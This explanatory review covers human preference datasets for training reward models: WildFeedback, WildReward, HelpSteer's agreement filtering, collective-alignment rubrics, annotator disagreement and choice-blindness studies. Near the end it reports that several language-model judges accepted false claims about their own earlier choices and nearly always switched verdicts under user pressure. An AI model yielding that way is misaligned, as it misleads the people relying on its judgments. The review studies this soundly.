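WildFeedback's 20,281 examples start from real users' complaints about chat responses. Because the complaints didn't include better responses, GPT-4 summarised what each user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers, and wrote a new response to fit the summary. The dataset labels the new response as preferred and the original as rejected. In other versions of the dataset, a smaller model wrote both responses. Users never compared the two responses in a pair.

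The researchers saw this weakness when they checked 500 examples. GPT-4 did not reliably choose the intended winner until they gave it the summary of the user's wishes as a checklist. Even then, it chose the winners written by smaller models only about half the time, and the researchers discarded the pairs that failed.

Shi and colleagues then trained three small chat models on WildFeedback and, for comparison, on UltraFeedback's prompts with new responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as its judge and corrects for length, the models trained on WildFeedback scored higher in five of six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The users' complaints may explain the higher scores, but so may WildFeedback's longer and more realistic prompts.

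*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat to train a reward model. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear verdict on the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team had an open model sort messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and removed the unclear ones in the middle, which left about 186,000 labelled responses.

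To make up for the lack of praise, Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. They also relabelled about 12,000 unclear messages as positive because the user had sent a similar, positive message within two turns. They tested the second rule on only 20 examples, 18 of which supported it. Both rules are risky, since people also ask follow-up questions when an answer has confused them.

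Complaints about refusals caused the most trouble. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on these objections learns to penalize refusals. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only 572 such cases, but the corrections raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

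The larger reward model did well against NVIDIA's model from HelpSteer2-Preference, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

| Benchmark | What it tests | WildReward (8 billion parameters) | NVIDIA's model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 86.0% | 93.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard | Resistance to misleading style | 69.7% | 47.8% |
| PPE, human | Predicting people's preferences | 62.5% | 64.2% |
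| PPE, correctness | Choosing correct answers | 65.6% | 63.2% |

Peng and colleagues think WildReward resists misleading style because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. The two reward models started from different language models, so the training data may not fully explain the difference. A more controlled experiment supports collecting feedback from ordinary users. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many people consistently produced a better reward model.

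WildReward turns each user message into a number from 1 to 4, and WildFeedback works from GPT-4's summary, so neither trains a reward model on the users' own words. Both also learn mainly from people who complain. Shi and colleagues found that users were about twice as likely to comment when dissatisfied, and warn that the data may represent a minority. Users who leave without commenting are missing from the data, whether they got a good answer or gave up. Some users also ask for things a developer shouldn't provide, such as "unfiltered" answers.

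### Asking the public about values

On a question such as whether people should stop eating beef, two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. NVIDIA gives its annotators shared guidelines and treats much of their disagreement as noise. Other projects set out to record disagreement, so they recruit people from many backgrounds. Like NVIDIA, they pay their participants, but they ask what people want from a chatbot instead of how well a response meets a fixed standard of helpfulness.

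For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive topics and explained their choices. They gave one ranking for themselves and another for the world at large, which can reveal differences that a single label for "better" would hide. On a question about beef, one participant's personal favourite was a response that defended beef as part of many cultures' heritage. The same participant ranked it last for the world, for which their first choice was a neutral response that left the decision to the reader.

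OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In one approach, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether the written explanations supported or contradicted the intention behind each change. This check would not have been possible with rankings alone. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

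The participants also rated possible criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released these as rubrics, or lists of criteria, for 986 prompts. About 15,000 criteria remained after cleaning, and some contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps such conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, which makes it easier to use but favours the majority's views.

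Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the rubrics predict people's choices on 140 prompts. They took the crowd's favourite response to each prompt and had a model rewrite it in two ways, once to meet more of the criteria and once only to make it clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked the three versions. The version with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, among both new and returning participants. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the higher-scoring version ranked higher in about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore help predict what other people want, but they leave many individual choices unexplained.

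Human-written rationales are expensive to collect. OpenAI paid participants $30 for each additional task, and the median task took about 22 minutes. Meta paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour for Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open multilingual preference dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 44% of the comparisons, or roughly 100,000, have a written explanation. One annotator, for example, praised a response for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Meta trained the annotators, tested their attention and had people audit the explanations.

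Zhang and colleagues also changed how the responses are generated, because people can only choose among the responses they are shown. If a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but four replies sampled independently from a model may all be secular. In tests of 21 models, the values in the English responses matched those of only 41% of the people surveyed. For Community Alignment, Meta therefore asked a model to write responses that reflect different values. At least 10 people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

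The explanations could help developers distinguish differences in values from careless answers. Zhang and colleagues expect them to be more useful for training than the general comments collected after each conversation in PRISM, an earlier dataset. They cite Just and colleagues' DPO method as one way to use the explanations. Their own training experiments used only labels, not explanations, and the labels came from GPT-4o.

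## How far annotators agree, before and after filtering

Unlike OpenAI and Meta, NVIDIA wanted labels that several people could agree on. Its papers report strong agreement between annotators, but the highest figures come from data NVIDIA had already filtered for agreement.

### Weighted kappa

Annotators score each HelpSteer preference pair from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no option for 0. Counting exact matches would be a poor way to measure agreement on this scale. It would treat 2 against 3 as badly as −3 against 3, and people who mostly use the same few scores would often match by luck. Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa deals with both problems:

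$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of pairs that one annotator scores $i$ and the other scores $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each annotator assigned the same mix of scores at random. The fraction is the average squared gap between the two annotators' scores divided by the average squared gap expected by chance. The coefficient is again 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

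Suppose Ana scores four pairs 3, 2, −2 and −3. Ben and Carl each match three of her four scores.

| Annotator | Scores | Average squared gap from Ana | Gap expected by chance | Weighted kappa with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2, 2, −2, −3 | 0.25 | 11.75 | 0.98 |
| Carl | −3, 2, −2, −3 | 9 | 13 | 0.31 |

Ordinary kappa, which counts only exact matches, is 0.67 for both Ben and Carl. Weighted kappa differs between them because Ben disagrees slightly about how much better the first winner is, while Carl picks the opposite winner.

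Wang and colleagues used this measure for HelpSteer2. They preferred it to measures designed for larger groups because, with about 1,000 annotators, the same few people rarely worked on the same tasks.

### From several scores to one label

For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues set aside any verdicts of "Neither response is valid", then turned the remaining scores into one label in four steps:

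1. Keep the three scores that are closest together.
2. Drop the pair if those three scores span more than 2 points.
3. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave out pairs with a result of 0 when training reward models.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same steps, except that a single "neither" verdict removes the whole pair. The first and third cases below are NVIDIA's own examples.

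| Scores | Closest three | Span | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | Drop the pair |
| −2, −2, −1, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 | −1.67 | −2: Response 1 is better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | 0: no use in training |
| −3, −3, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2: Response 2 is better |

In the second case, one annotator thought Response 2 was much better, but the final label doesn't reflect this. In the third, two of three annotators preferred Response 1. A majority vote would count that as a win for Response 1, while NVIDIA's method treats it as a tie.

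The last case is more troubling because two of five annotators found Response 1 much better, yet the pair enters training as a clear win for Response 2. The filter can never drop a pair with five scores, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and any three scores on the same side of zero lie within 2 points of each other. NVIDIA brought in extra annotators when the first three disagreed widely about helpfulness, so some of the most disputed pairs were the hardest to remove.

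The first step makes more sense if an outlying score is a mistake. In an example from Wang and colleagues' slides on HelpSteer2, five annotators rate a response's helpfulness 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average of all five scores is 0.8, while the average of the three closest to each other is 0.

### What the filtered figures measure

The filter had a large effect on agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference.

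| Stage | Weighted kappa | NVIDIA's description |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.489 | Moderate |
| After keeping the closest three and dropping wide spans | 0.843 | Strong |
| After also leaving out zeros | 0.878 | Strong |

The limit on the span removed 10% of tasks, and 22% of the remaining pairs scored 0 and were also excluded. Together, these filters removed roughly 30% of the tasks before training, leaving 7,118 pairs.

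The last increase follows from the rules. After the filter removes pairs with a wide span of scores, annotators can disagree about which response is better only if all their scores are −1 or 1. If three such scores are split, their average always rounds to 0. Leaving out pairs that score 0 therefore removes these disagreements, and annotators on the remaining 7,118 pairs can differ only about how much better the preferred response is.

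A simple calculation shows how much agreement the filter can create by itself. Imagine three annotators who ignore the responses and roll a die marked −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Their raw kappa would be 0. The filter would keep 60 of the 216 possible combinations, with a kappa of 0.83, or 0.86 without the zeros. These are close to NVIDIA's figures of 0.843 and 0.878. (The software library that NVIDIA cites counts −1 and 1 as one step apart by default if 0 never occurs, in which case the dice would reach 0.76 and 0.77.)

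NVIDIA's annotators agreed more than random scoring would produce. With three random scores per pair, the span limit would remove 72% of the pairs, but it removed only 10% of NVIDIA's, although the extra annotators also helped some pairs survive. The raw kappa and the share of dropped pairs are therefore much better evidence of agreement than the filtered kappa. A raw kappa of 0.489 means that the average squared gap between annotators' scores was about half what chance would produce.

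The HelpSteer2 ratings have a similar problem. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after NVIDIA removed the most disputed samples. The slides credit the first increase to clearer guidance for annotators. Wang and colleagues' paper also lists keeping the closest three ratings and removing annotators who often disagreed with others. The guidance probably helped, but these figures can't show how much. Over the project, NVIDIA and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

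### Agreement by subject and contractor

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall and above 0.8 in every subset. They attribute this to strict recruitment, quality control and the filter. Their results table doesn't include agreement before filtering, so readers can't tell from it how much of the agreement is due to the specialist annotators.

| Data | Contractor | Main prompt source | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of labels | Most common labels |
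|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | 0.896 | 2.04 | Near −2 and 2 |
| STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | 0.894 | 2.06 | Near −2 and 2 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0.897 | 1.92 | Near −2 and 2 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0.857 | 1.70 | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0.878 | 1.72 | Near 0 |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others because its kappa leaves out zeros, while the HelpSteer3 analysis includes them. The fairer figure for HelpSteer2-Preference is 0.843, which makes HelpSteer3's advantage larger.

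The lower multilingual kappa may only reflect milder labels, not weaker agreement. When labels cluster near the middle, annotators' scores are often close by chance, so the same gap between them lowers kappa more. If the General subset's labels were spread like the multilingual ones, with the gaps between annotators unchanged, its kappa would be roughly 0.85. A contractor that encourages firm verdicts can therefore raise kappa even if its annotators' scores are no closer together.

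Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the milder multilingual labels. Training may have been firmer at Scale AI, or the prompts from ShareGPT may have been easier because users wrote them for the weaker models of early 2023. Neither the contractor nor the source of the prompts can explain all five rows. Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels are mild, and the Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their labels are firm. Difficulty could still be the reason if code separates good models from bad ones more sharply than ordinary questions do. Scale AI may also have changed its training between the two projects. Giving both contractors the same sample of pairs would help settle the question.

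### Position bias

Agreement statistics can't reveal a bias that all annotators share. If everyone reads Response 2 last and slightly favours it for that reason, their scores will still agree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of the difference came from "slightly better" ratings, which went to Response 2 in 18.5% of pairs and to Response 1 in 14.8%.

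Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, but Wang and colleagues also suggest that annotators may have favoured the response they had read most recently. The helpfulness ratings also favour Response 2, which was rated higher in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. These ratings don't help decide between the two explanations, because annotators rated the responses one after the other, so recency could have affected the ratings too.

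The labels in HelpSteer3-Preference average −0.003, which suggests almost no position bias overall, but the subsets lean in opposite directions. The Code labels average −0.128, in favour of Response 1, while those in the other three subsets average between 0.023 and 0.042, in favour of Response 2. All these leanings are small compared with the spread of the labels. Recency alone does not easily explain the Code result, and uneven assignment of models to positions seems more likely there. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing the same pairs to different annotators in opposite orders.

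### Mistakes or differences of taste

The case for filtering is that outlying annotators "tend to be mistaken", as Wang and colleagues found when they inspected early HelpSteer3 feedback by hand. Their example is an annotator who finds a response slightly helpful when four others find it perfectly helpful. They also think wide disagreement usually means someone overlooked or misunderstood an important part of the response.

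This is plausible for one person against four, but the inspection was informal and the researchers don't give a count. It is less convincing for a three-to-two split, which the filter can also turn into a firm label. NVIDIA's papers also allow for other causes. The HelpSteer2 paper describes its 2-point limit as a compromise, since disagreement can also come from personal preference.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence against treating disagreement as error. Its team is different from the one behind Community Alignment, and three of its members also worked on HelpSteer2. They studied MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 as it was before NVIDIA removed the disputed samples. Weighted kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where they calculated it from differences in helpfulness ratings.

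The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. This definition excludes mild splits such as −1, −1 and 1. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs were diverging, compared with 39% in MultiPref. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref | Example |
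|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 44% | 38% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift |
| Format | 32% | 20% | Lists or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot |
| Errors | 24% | 14% | A flawed answer to a question about number theory |
| Unclear request | 22% | 20% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| Taste in writing | 22% | 14% | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
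| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |

In the database example, one response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. An annotator could reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of disagreements.

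The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6) when they independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Responses also often differ in length when annotators agree, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused a dispute. Classifying undisputed pairs in the same way would strengthen the argument. Even so, errors played a part in only about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases, which is evidence against the view that disagreement is mostly carelessness.

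The two findings are compatible if lone outliers are often mistaken while more even splits usually reflect taste or an unclear prompt. NVIDIA's filter uses only the distance between scores, so it can't separate the two cases. NVIDIA found that a reward model scored one point higher on RewardBench when trained without the most disputed samples, but that benchmark has one right answer per question, so it can't measure how well a model handles differences of taste.

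### Training on disagreement

Developers could instead train on the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns annotators' votes into a "soft label", the share of votes for the more popular response. A tie counts as half a vote for each side. The scores −1, −1 and 1, which NVIDIA's filter turns into 0, become a soft label of 67% for Response 1. The scores −2, −2, −1 and 3 become 75% for Response 1, and −3, −1, 2 and 3 become an even split. The soft label includes the dissenting votes but not the strength of each annotator's preference.

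The paper applies this method to HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, among other data. HelpSteer3 is a poor test of the method because NVIDIA filtered the scores before publishing them. A pair with three remaining scores can only have a soft label of 67% or 100%, no matter how divided the original annotators were.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward model. With an ordinary scalar reward model, a small gap between two rewards could mean that everyone finds the responses similar or that people are sharply divided. The new model predicts an average reward and a variance for each response. It assumes that the difference between two rewards follows a bell curve. A difference above 0.5 means that an annotator prefers A, one below −0.5 means that the annotator prefers B, and anything between is a tie.

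If the average difference is 1 in favour of A and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that about 84% of annotators will prefer A and almost none will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 60% will prefer A and 23% will prefer B.

The team tested whether reward models could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HelpSteer2, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every annotator's label scored 0.49. The new model scored 0.58 and predicted preferences about as accurately (68.4% against 67.8%). Another version, which predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings, scored 0.65 but was slightly less accurate on preferences (65.9%). A reward model can therefore preserve disagreement without losing accuracy, though even the best version was only modestly good at identifying divisive pairs.

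Preserving every vote also has risks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and varied, and a soft label mixes all three. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues) warns that agreement between annotators is an unreliable guide to how strong a preference is.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, point to decades of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding a real opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. If they are right, some disagreements between annotators are neither mistakes nor differences of taste, and annotators can also agree without having a real preference. If three indifferent annotators each pick −1 or 1 at random, they will all pick the same response a quarter of the time, and the pair will pass NVIDIA's filter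 as a genuine slight preference. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later would show how stable their preferences are.

Written rationales could help distinguish these cases. A dissenter who names a real bug that the others missed deserves more weight than one who misread the prompt, while one who wanted a shorter answer has different taste. However, for the HelpSteer3 feedback, NVIDIA kept only the texts of the three annotators who agreed most, which removed the dissenters' reasons along with their ratings.

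## What annotators write, and whether it explains their choices

A written reason can help settle a dispute between annotators only if it is specific and reflects what the annotator noticed. NVIDIA has counted what its annotators write about, but it is harder to tell whether the reasons they give are their real ones. Psychologists were already studying that question in the 1970s.

### What the justifications discuss

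HelpSteer2-Preference contains 24,698 justifications, about 2.7 per pair, with an average of four sentences each. These figures exclude justifications that NVIDIA left out because they never state a preference. Wang and colleagues read some of the excluded texts and found lists of strengths and weaknesses without a verdict, and comparisons on a single quality. Nearly all the texts they kept compare the two responses. Almost 98% mention both, and 53% contain the word "because".

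The team used two methods to find out what annotators discuss. In the first, they took one justification per pair (6,618 in all), listed the 500 most common words, and picked out by hand those related to each of the five rated qualities. They chose "useful" for helpfulness, "wrong" for correctness, "vague" for coherence, "thorough" for verbosity and "simple" for complexity, among others, then counted the justifications containing these words. In the second, they had an NVIDIA language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, answer a yes-or-no question about each quality, such as whether the comparison discusses "the verbosity or succinctness of the response(s)".

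The 2025 HelpSteer3-Preference paper repeated the keyword count on the older dataset with the same list of words and got very different results.

| Quality | Keywords, 2024 count | Keywords, 2025 count | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% |

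Wang and colleagues attribute the low 2024 figures to words that such a list misses. In an example from their guidelines, two responses explain photosynthesis, and the justification says that both answer correctly but one has better style and formatting and adds more facts. The list contains "correct", "fact" and "format", but not "correctly", "facts" or "formatting", so the method finds no matches. It can also produce false matches. The justification for the renewable-energy pair praises "additional information", which counts towards correctness although the annotator isn't discussing accuracy.

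The 2024 figures are probably wrong, because words such as "correct", "complete", "information" and "missing" should appear in more than an eighth of texts that compare two answers in about 100 words. Both keyword counts used the same list, so words missing from it can't explain why the counts differ. The choice of texts can't explain the difference either, since the 6,618 justifications are about as long as the rest.

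Even the newer count differs from the language model's figures, probably because they measure different things. The count treats "list" and "numbered" as coherence words, but the model's question was only about coherence or clarity. "Detailed" counts towards verbosity, though an annotator may use it to mean that a response is more complete. The model's 77.5% for helpfulness is also hard to interpret, because almost any argument for preferring a response could count as discussing its helpfulness. All three columns still put correctness well above verbosity, and complexity last. The exact percentages deserve little trust until someone compares them with human readers' judgments.

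Wang and colleagues also had the model check the justifications for 24 factors from earlier research on what sways people and language models. About 90% discuss at least one factor close to the five rated qualities, such as how informative (63.7%) or well written (38.0%) a response is. Only 5.9% mention style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mention sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's beliefs or imitating their writing). The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked.

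That may be right, but annotators who know that charm shouldn't count have good reason not to mention it, even when it decided their choice. The figures for style and flattery would therefore be low whether or not these influenced annotators.

### Shorter texts in HelpSteer3

The same keywords turn up less often in the shorter justifications that Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer3-Preference.

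| Subset | Average length (characters) | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 228 | 17.2% | 49.4% | 50.0% | 31.3% | 8.6% |
| STEM | 223 | 17.7% | 62.4% | 56.5% | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Code | 247 | 19.6% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% | 12.5% |
| Multilingual | 144 | 10.5% | 41.9% | 39.1% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| All | 215 | 16.5% | 49.4% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 9.2% |

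The multilingual texts have the lowest figures in every column, but they are also the shortest. The required opening ("@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2") takes up 47 of the 144 characters, which leaves room for about one reason, so a low percentage doesn't mean the annotators cared less about correctness.

The STEM and Code texts are about as long as the General ones, so those comparisons are fairer. Annotators mention correctness more often in both than in General, and Wang and colleagues point out that facts matter more in these subjects than in a story. Code annotators also mention length and complexity more often. The researchers trace this to the guidelines, which told these annotators to check that programs have enough comments and follow established coding styles. If so, the justifications partly reflect what NVIDIA asked annotators to look for.

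Annotators were supposed to use length only to break ties, but nearly a third of justifications contain a word such as "concise" or "detailed". Some of these annotators may have meant completeness, which they were supposed to reward, and a keyword count can't separate them from those who just liked a longer answer.

### Checking reasons against labels

Researchers can also infer from the labels what annotators reward and compare that with the annotators' written explanations. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with Community Alignment, the Meta dataset in which many annotators explained their choices.

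They first turned each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then broke each difference down into a few of 32 possible features, four per pair on average. GPT-5 read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words, for example "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options". Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature affects the chance that a response wins:

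$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ response A has than B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. A positive $\beta_j$ means annotators tend to choose responses with more of the feature when length is held constant. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, while emphasising practical steps over general advice raises it by 17 points.

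The researchers then had GPT-5 compare 5,000 annotators' explanations with the features active in each pair. GPT-5 classified 60.4% of the explanations as mentioning at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. In one matching explanation, an annotator said they chose a bicycle tour plan because the list format made the route easier to follow. Movva and colleagues found this agreement surprisingly high, given that many explanations are short or vague.

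The result shows that annotators usually write about real differences between the responses. It is weaker evidence that those differences decided the choice. The network finds the active features from the responses, without using the labels, so they are the main ways the two responses differ. Someone who chose on a whim and then pointed to the most obvious difference would produce a match too. GPT-5 also had instructions to ignore direction, so an explanation counted as a match whether the annotator praised the feature or complained about it.

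A stronger test would be whether explanations predict an annotator's later choices. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. If annotators who write that they like paragraphs later choose them, their explanations probably reflect a real preference.

Reasons inferred from labels can also be misleading. Responses that emphasise sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, which could be mistaken for hostility to environmental concerns, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response suggested renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Another annotator, who asked about paella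 in Barcelona, praised a response for including "locally sourced and sustainable resourses". A model trained on the labels might learn to avoid sustainability altogether, whereas the annotators' written comments could show that they objected to irrelevance.

### Letting people correct the inferred reasons

Most choices have many possible explanations. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and comes earlier in the alphabet. People know which of these is likely to matter, but an ordinary preference model treats both as possible reasons.

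The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed these into ten dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth for films. They tested the dimensions with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films, each making 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the model had inferred from it, and could keep or remove each one. Others could move each statement along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". A third group only made choices.

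| Type of feedback | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each reason | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adjust each reason on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The changes are relative to a model that uses the same ten dimensions but learns only from the choices. In three of the four cases, people's corrections improved predictions of their other choices, so people can report something about their preferences that can't be learned from a few choices alone. The advantage was greatest after the first few choices and shrank as the model learned from more of them. Such feedback may therefore add less to a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs.

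In the fourth case, film-goers who kept or removed reasons clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used this feedback, although the feedback had not made predictions more accurate. People can therefore find an account of their own reasons convincing even when it does not improve predictions.

Participants in these experiments edited ready-made statements instead of writing their own. Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chat responses, but without human participants. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options for chat responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. This suggests that reasons for preferring a chat response are harder to reduce to a short list.

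### Defending a choice one did not make

In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people instead described differences that did not exist. In a 2005 study of what psychologists call choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked for the reasons behind the choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

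Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same deception with chat responses. Fifty people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset. The responses were 50 to 500 characters long. After half of the choices, participants had to explain their choice on a new page that showed only one response. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it.

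Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The next page showed the other response instead, and the participant praised it for saying that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon.

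The 91% that went unnoticed might suggest that most of the explanations were invented, but the texts themselves show something more mixed.

| What the explanation refers to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, because it is too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the wrong response in only about a fifth of their explanations. In more than a third, they described the response they had actually chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. One participant wrote that the response "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true only of the original choice. These participants evidently remembered some of their reasons. Language models sorted the explanations, with some manual checking, so the exact shares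 are uncertain, but a modest number of errors would not change the overall pattern.

Vague explanations may be the bigger problem for anyone who collects rationales. "Good response. I like it" could describe either response, so neither a reader nor a reward model can learn much from it. NVIDIA's rules against vague or very short feedback should make such explanations less common.

HelpSteer's annotators also worked under different conditions. They compared two responses in detail, and almost all of their justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference discuss both. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. Participants may also have noticed a swap but assumed they had clicked the wrong button, or thought it wasn't worth mentioning. 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who never objected during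 the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu concludes that the preferences behind RLHF are partly constructed while people are answering. The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about labels. It shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of a real preference, since the explanations for undetected swaps were no different in length or timing from the ordinary ones. But participants had already chosen when the swap took place, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have chosen differently on another day.

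Wu then ran a similar test on 15 language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose a response, explained why, and was then calmly told that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models seem to have caught the mistake by rereading their own explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when it had explained its choice, but 51.7% when it had not. Nearly all the models gave way when a user said that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, with the typical model switching its choice 91% of the time. An LLM judge's written reasons therefore need checking as much as a person's do.

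### Does explaining a judgment change it?

There is evidence that having to explain a rating can make people more careful, but also that it can lead them to favour whatever is easiest to explain.

The evidence that writing rationales makes annotators take more care comes from people who rated how relevant web pages were to a search. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues required workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to support each rating with a rationale of a set type. Across 10,000 judgments, experienced workers took almost no longer with a rationale than without one. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), a later analysis by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, reports the same result for time and also reports that judgments were more reliable with rationales. In *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), many of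 the same researchers extended the method to about 25,000 judgments and used the rationales to study why assessors disagree.

If this carried over to chat responses, rationales would improve the labels even if nobody read them. The saving in time probably doesn't carry over. Whether a web page is relevant to a search is a yes-or-no judgment, and one piece of support may be enough. HelpSteer3's annotators had to write at least 110 words about each pair, which takes time even with practice. The gain in reliability is more plausible, because an annotator who has to name a mistake must first find one. The HelpSteer data can't show whether this happens, because every annotator had to write. A simple experiment would have some annotators explain their choices and others only choose, then compare both groups' labels with those of experts.

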